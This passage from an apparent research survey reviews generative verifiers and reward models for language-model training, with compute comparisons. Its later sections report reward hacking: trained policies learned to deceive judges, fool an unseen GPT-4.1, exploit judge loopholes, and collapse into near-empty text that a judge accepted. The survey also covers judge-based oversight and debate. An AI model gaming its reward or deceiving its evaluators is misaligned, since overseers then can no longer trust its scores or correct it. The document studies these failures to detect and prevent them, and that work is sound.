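At an equal token budget, ThinkPRM beat the same base model used as an untrained judge by 7.2% on a set of 200 olympiad-level problems. The judge got worse when it had to continue past 16,000 tokens. Given the same number of tokens, several separate checks worked only slightly better than one check that the model repeatedly revised. The comparisons with scalar models and majority voting used the same number of solutions but did not equalize compute. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, so its lead in those tests, like the 2024 results, may come partly from using more compute.

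A verifier can also test a step by running code. In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model analyzes a step in words, writes a program to test it, and sees the program's output before giving a verdict. Its 23,000 training examples needed no human step labels. Instead, another model completed the solution 32 to 128 times from each step, and the team used the share of correct answers to estimate the chance of success. A step counted as correct if that chance was at least 80% of what it had been before the step. With 64 completions per step, labeling a ten-step solution takes 640 completions. The team then discarded about half of the data because a second model disagreed with at least one label.

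The results come from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which verifiers must find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none:

| Process reward model | Training examples | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Generative 7B, verdicts only | 23,000 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM 7B, one check | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM 7B, average of eight checks | 23,000 | 80.5 |
| Scalar Qwen 7B | about 344,000 | 73.5 |
| Scalar Qwen 72B | about 344,000 | 78.3 |

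Most of the improvement over bare verdicts came from the written analysis. A version trained without code scored 78.8 with eight checks. The 7B model beat the 72B model, but the comparison didn't use equal compute. The 72B model reads a solution once, while the 7B model writes eight analyses and eight programs for every step. Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal token budgets.

Reading can add substantially to the compute used in step-by-step checking. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628. The solver, Qwen3-14B, wrote 5,284 tokens and read 795 per attempt. The compute used by the verifier would cover 8 solver attempts if only written tokens count, and 19 if read tokens count equally.

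Both methods in that experiment could decline to answer. Self-consistency with 8 attempts answered only when all 8 agreed, and was right 29 times out of 35 (83%). The verifier was right 92 times out of 105 (88%) over three runs. The difference is fewer than two correct answers per 35.

### Reasoning only when uncertain

If many judgments are easy, a verifier can save compute by writing rationales only for the hard ones. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to compare two responses with or without a rationale. The model first predicts a single token, A or B. If the two probabilities are close and too much probability falls on other tokens, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes a rationale before deciding.

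The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 77.6 on three benchmarks when it never wrote rationales and 84.2 when it always did. The mixed approach scored 84.3 with 22.5% fewer tokens than always writing rationales. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, which has harder comparisons.

A scalar model built on the same base model averaged 83.2 without generating any text. It was trained on 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples. In this case, the rationales seem to have reduced the need for training data more than they raised the accuracy a model of this size can reach.

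Agreement between quick answers can also show when reasoning is necessary. E-GRM, which Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reason Only When Needed*, samples five short answers and stops if at least four agree. Otherwise it writes several longer responses, and a small scalar model chooses the best. A judge's short answers can be verdicts, so this test can be used even when the responses being judged have no final answers to compare.

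On MATH, 58% of the problems needed no long reasoning. Selective reasoning cut operations from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion and waiting time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, or about a third each. Xue and colleagues report larger savings, of 49% and 62%, but the 49% is the increase in operations when the selective method is switched off. Accuracy was also higher with selective reasoning, at 78.4% compared with 75.2%, so long reasoning may have introduced errors on easy problems.

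### One model as solver and verifier

Reinforcement learning on mathematics already produces many solutions that a program has marked right or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used them a second time, to train the solver as its own verifier. Their method, RL^V, adds a verification term to the usual objective:

$$J_{\text{unified}} = J_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{verify}}$$

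Here $\lambda$ is the weight on verification, not a ratio of lengths. The second term trains the model to judge solutions with a "Yes" or "No" and no rationale, as in the simplest form of Zhang's method. Checking a solution therefore takes one pass and no second model. When answering a problem, the model can weight each solution's vote by the probability it assigns to "Yes".

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, RL^V needed 8 to 32 times less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. That comparison favors RL^V, because the ordinary model also had to judge its own solutions with a single word, without being trained to do so. In a more demanding test, RL^V was about as accurate as a separate verifier trained on the same solutions, so using one model to both solve and verify did little harm to verification.

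Giving verification more weight in training could make the solver much less accurate, depending on the training algorithm. With GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for its group, a larger weight raised the verifier's accuracy from about 50% to 80% but cut the solver's from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for the other solutions, the solver did best at a weight of about 1, where the verifier was also strong.

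Having the model give its verdict as a word also worked better than adding a separate numerical output, which made the model worse at both tasks. But RL^V doesn't produce the rationales that gave Zhang's method most of its advantage. Sareen and colleagues leave rationales to future work because training the model to write them would require examples of written checks or reinforcement learning for verification itself.

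## Training a model against a generative verifier

A verifier that ranks finished solutions well can still fail as a training reward. In Best-of-N, the verifier doesn't influence what the generator writes, so the verifier's errors matter only when the generator happens to produce a solution that the verifier misjudges. In reinforcement learning, each update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including outputs that scored well by mistake.

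Suppose, for illustration, that one output in 1,000 is worthless but has some feature that earns the verifier's top score. With 32 samples per problem, such an output appears on about 3% of problems, so Best-of-N accuracy barely falls. In a training run with 1,000 samples per step, about one appears at every step. Rewarding it makes similar outputs more likely, and the policy may eventually produce little else.

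*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $B$ is the judge's systematic bias (toward long answers, for example), and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$. The formula also suggests that rationale voting, which averages over 32 rationales in Zhang's verifier, reduces the noise but doesn't remove an error that most of the rationales share.

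Neither Zhang's paper nor SynthLabs' tested a verifier by training a policy against it. Su and colleagues did, with good results, but their verifier could compare each response with an expert's answer. Even a reference answer does not guarantee good results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a policy collapsed into almost empty text, which was marked as correct by a judge that had a reference answer.

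### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study from Meta and Yale, compared judges that reason in writing with judges that only output a score. It covers requests that have no checkable answer, so it used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for the truth. This "gold" judge scored each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to reproduce its scores and then supplied the rewards for training, and the gold judge graded the resulting policies. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold judge's fall, the policy is hacking its reward.

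The small judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which the team trained on about 164,000 scored responses. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score alone. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's score and $s$ the gold judge's. A score two points off earns about 0.95. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed output.

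The policies were three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They trained for up to 1,200 steps on requests that were not in the judges' training data. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This extends Zhang's use of the probability of "Yes" to a scale with more scores.

Training against non-reasoning judges led to reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold-judge scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help.

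Training against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also raised the gold judge's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of answering better. The Llama policy did this consistently in the roughly 100 responses they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the deception did not stop it.

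The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training. It judged the policies' answers on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a win rate of 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. The other two policies did not reach that level, and the Llama policy scored only 39.1% on difficult prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

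The high gold scores therefore don't show that reasoning made the judges robust. Both kinds of judge rewarded bad outputs, but the gold judge's scores revealed this only for the non-reasoning judges.

### Why similar test scores hid the difference

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 held-out responses. The scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, multiplied by 100:

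| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High, through deception |
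| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High, through deception |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet policies trained against it got much lower gold scores. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but training against them had opposite outcomes. Agreement was measured on held-out responses from ordinary models that had never trained against these judges, so it can't show how a judge will score the unusual outputs a policy produces after hundreds of updates.

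High gold scores depended on access to the gold judge's reasoning and on the length of that reasoning. Judges that learned to reason for about 43 tokens led to severe reward hacking, those that wrote about 200 did better, and only those that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the results in the last row. One possible explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so both overrate the same outputs. The study does not test this, and the result with GPT-4.1 suggests that other models share some of the weaknesses.

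Reasoning judges also took a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used four nodes of eight A100 GPUs to train a policy and four more to run its judge. A full 120-hour run took about 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Singhi and colleagues' compute formula counts the rationales for a single problem, but in training the judge has to write one for every response the policy samples. Comparing pairs took about six times as long, because the judge has to compare each response with all the others in its group.

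### Judge quality and the gap to the policy

If test scores can mislead, developers need other ways to estimate how badly a judge will fail. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) examined whether this depends on the gap in ability between policy and judge, or on the judge's quality regardless of the policy. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw no reference answer, had no training as verifiers, and answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale.

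Five of the pairings show the pattern. The policy is the same 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 33% of the test problems before this training:

| Judge | Ranking quality at start (AUC) | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
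| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. The fooled fraction is the share of wrong answers that the judge initially rejected but came to accept, averaged over steps 101 to 150:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

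where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is that rate before training.

No pairing of policy and judge improved average accuracy by more than 4 points, though the judges' acceptance rate rose in every case where Wang recorded it. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the direct reward.

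Most of the wrong answers that passed were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41. A written check might well have caught this error, but the experiment did not include one.

Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the ability gap and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger ability advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the ability-gap explanation predicts. But 12 pairings were too few to distinguish statistically between judge quality and the ability gap as explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy,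 and the two were about equally good at solving the problems.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws that a given policy never finds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the prediction rests on a pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that the policy can expect a reward for it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

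$N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in these experiments), $\hat{p}$ is how often the policy produces the pattern before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that makes up 4% of responses and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about twice, although the judge is more vulnerable to it.

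Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 known patterns in 36 runs with seven judges, which compared a small model's mathematics answers with reference answers. The unmodified model produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so in most runs the team added them to its fine-tuning data, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of examples.

Policies learned to exploit a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. In six further runs with only two added patterns, the policies again exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first every time. Exposure was less reliable for predicting what happened later, because a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first.

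All 12 runs used hard problems. Few honest attempts earn a reward on such problems, so under GRPO a worthless answer that the verifier accepts gets a reward far above its group's average. An accepted exploit on hard problems pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as one on easy problems. As in the Meta study, a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than its base model, 97.9% to 93.3%, but policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one.

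This audit costs much less than a failed training run, but it requires a list of patterns to look for, and nobody had one for the strategy that the Llama policy in the Meta study developed late in training.

### Judging the rationale as well as the verdict

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and training can then teach the policy to produce more of what the judge wrongly rewards. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is comforting, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers the comforting response, but its stated reason is that the response has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points rather than to comfort the user.

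Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reasons in a reference rationale. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Training with Qwen3-14B improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, while training with RRM-32B made the policy's performance collapse. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a mismatched rationale, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

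Across the reward models they tried, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). How often a model gave both a right verdict and a matching rationale correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These figures come from only a handful of reward models, several of which the team had trained itself. The measure also casts some doubt on gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the Meta study, since 37.9% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a mismatched rationale.

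The proposed remedy is to reward a judge in training only when its verdict is right and a meta reward model finds that its rationale matches the reference. DeepSeek's meta reward model, by contrast, filters finished judgments and learns only from whether their verdicts were right. For a 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3, the results were:

| Training of the judge | Right verdicts | Mismatched rationales among them | Average score of the trained policy |
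|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Reward for verdict and rationale | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy averages cover eight other benchmarks, on which the policy started at 53.9. Rewarding verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. About two thirds of the policy's further gain from checking rationales came from three benchmarks of general requests. One of these was Arena-Hard, where the Meta study's policy had scored well by deception. However, deceiving a judge can't explain why scores on competition mathematics also rose, from 64.8 to 67.2 on AIME 2025.

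The method needs a reference rationale for every training example. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of them after being shown the correct verdict, a practice that had hurt SynthLabs' judge on unfamiliar tasks. This judge isn't trained to imitate the rationales, which may make the practice safer, but it can still lose its reward for giving a valid reason that isn't in the reference.

Developers have also used this kind of check in training a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company StepFun, describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. During that reward model's training, a meta reward model lowers its reward when it reaches the right preference through flawed logic. In a test on an internal model, this version did 0.5% to 3% better than the ordinary one on every benchmark. The test lasted 200 training steps, whereas gold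 scores in the Meta study began to climb steeply only after 700 or more. The test therefore doesn't show whether the check would prevent deception in a longer run.

### A proof writer trained against a proof verifier

A proof is right or wrong, unlike a response to an open-ended request, but a program can't check a proof in ordinary language by comparing its last line with a known result. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a team at DeepSeek trained a verifier that lists a proof's errors and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored the first proofs used to train it.

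A verifier rewarded only for scoring proofs correctly can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it lists. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, trained a meta-verifier on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's accuracy in scoring proofs did not fall. The higher quality score is weaker evidence of improvement than an expert review would be.

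The proof writer then trained against this verifier. It had to assess its own proof, and its reward, for output in the required format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ rewards an accurate and well-founded self-assessment. If the verifier judges correctly, a writer that submits a worthless proof and admits it can still earn 0.24. One that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing.

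Shao and colleagues kept training their verifier as the writer improved, whereas the judges in the Meta study stayed fixed. The researchers collected proofs that were hard to judge, generated many analyses of each, and used the meta-verifier to check the errors that the analyses reported. This process produced new training labels for the verifier, and in the last two rounds it replaced human labeling entirely. It labels a proof as correct if no analysis finds a valid error, so a flawed proof would enter the training data as correct if every analysis missed its errors.

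Mathematicians graded the final competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 analyses of each, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Because people did the grading, the scores are good evidence that training against a generative verifier can produce real ability. They don't show which safeguard mattered, because the team didn't test the system with a fixed verifier or without the meta-verifier.

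### Language-model judges as oversight

Developers who use language-model judges for oversight want them to detect bad behavior in models whose work people can't easily check. There, the judge may be weaker than the model it oversees, and developers have no correct answers they can use to tell when training has started to go wrong.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, simulated this situation at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge, and used the correct answers only to measure results. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while rewards kept rising, so a developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising rewards.

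In debate, the alternative, the same model also acts as a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If a share $r$ of the votes accepts the solution, the solver gets a reward of $r$ and the critic gets $1 - r$. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation.

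Another precaution is to evaluate the policy with judges that were not used in its training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and takes their unanimous judgment on each criterion, so a policy looks better than it is only if its answers mislead three models from different companies. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth, which is sensible because the Llama policy's answers misled GPT-4.1 even though the policy was never trained against it.

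A high score from a judge, even an independent one, is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on judges' rewards behaves well. The researchers in the Meta study discovered the deception by reading the outputs themselves. Reading outputs is most useful late in training, when the policy's outputs least resemble the ones developers tested the judge on.
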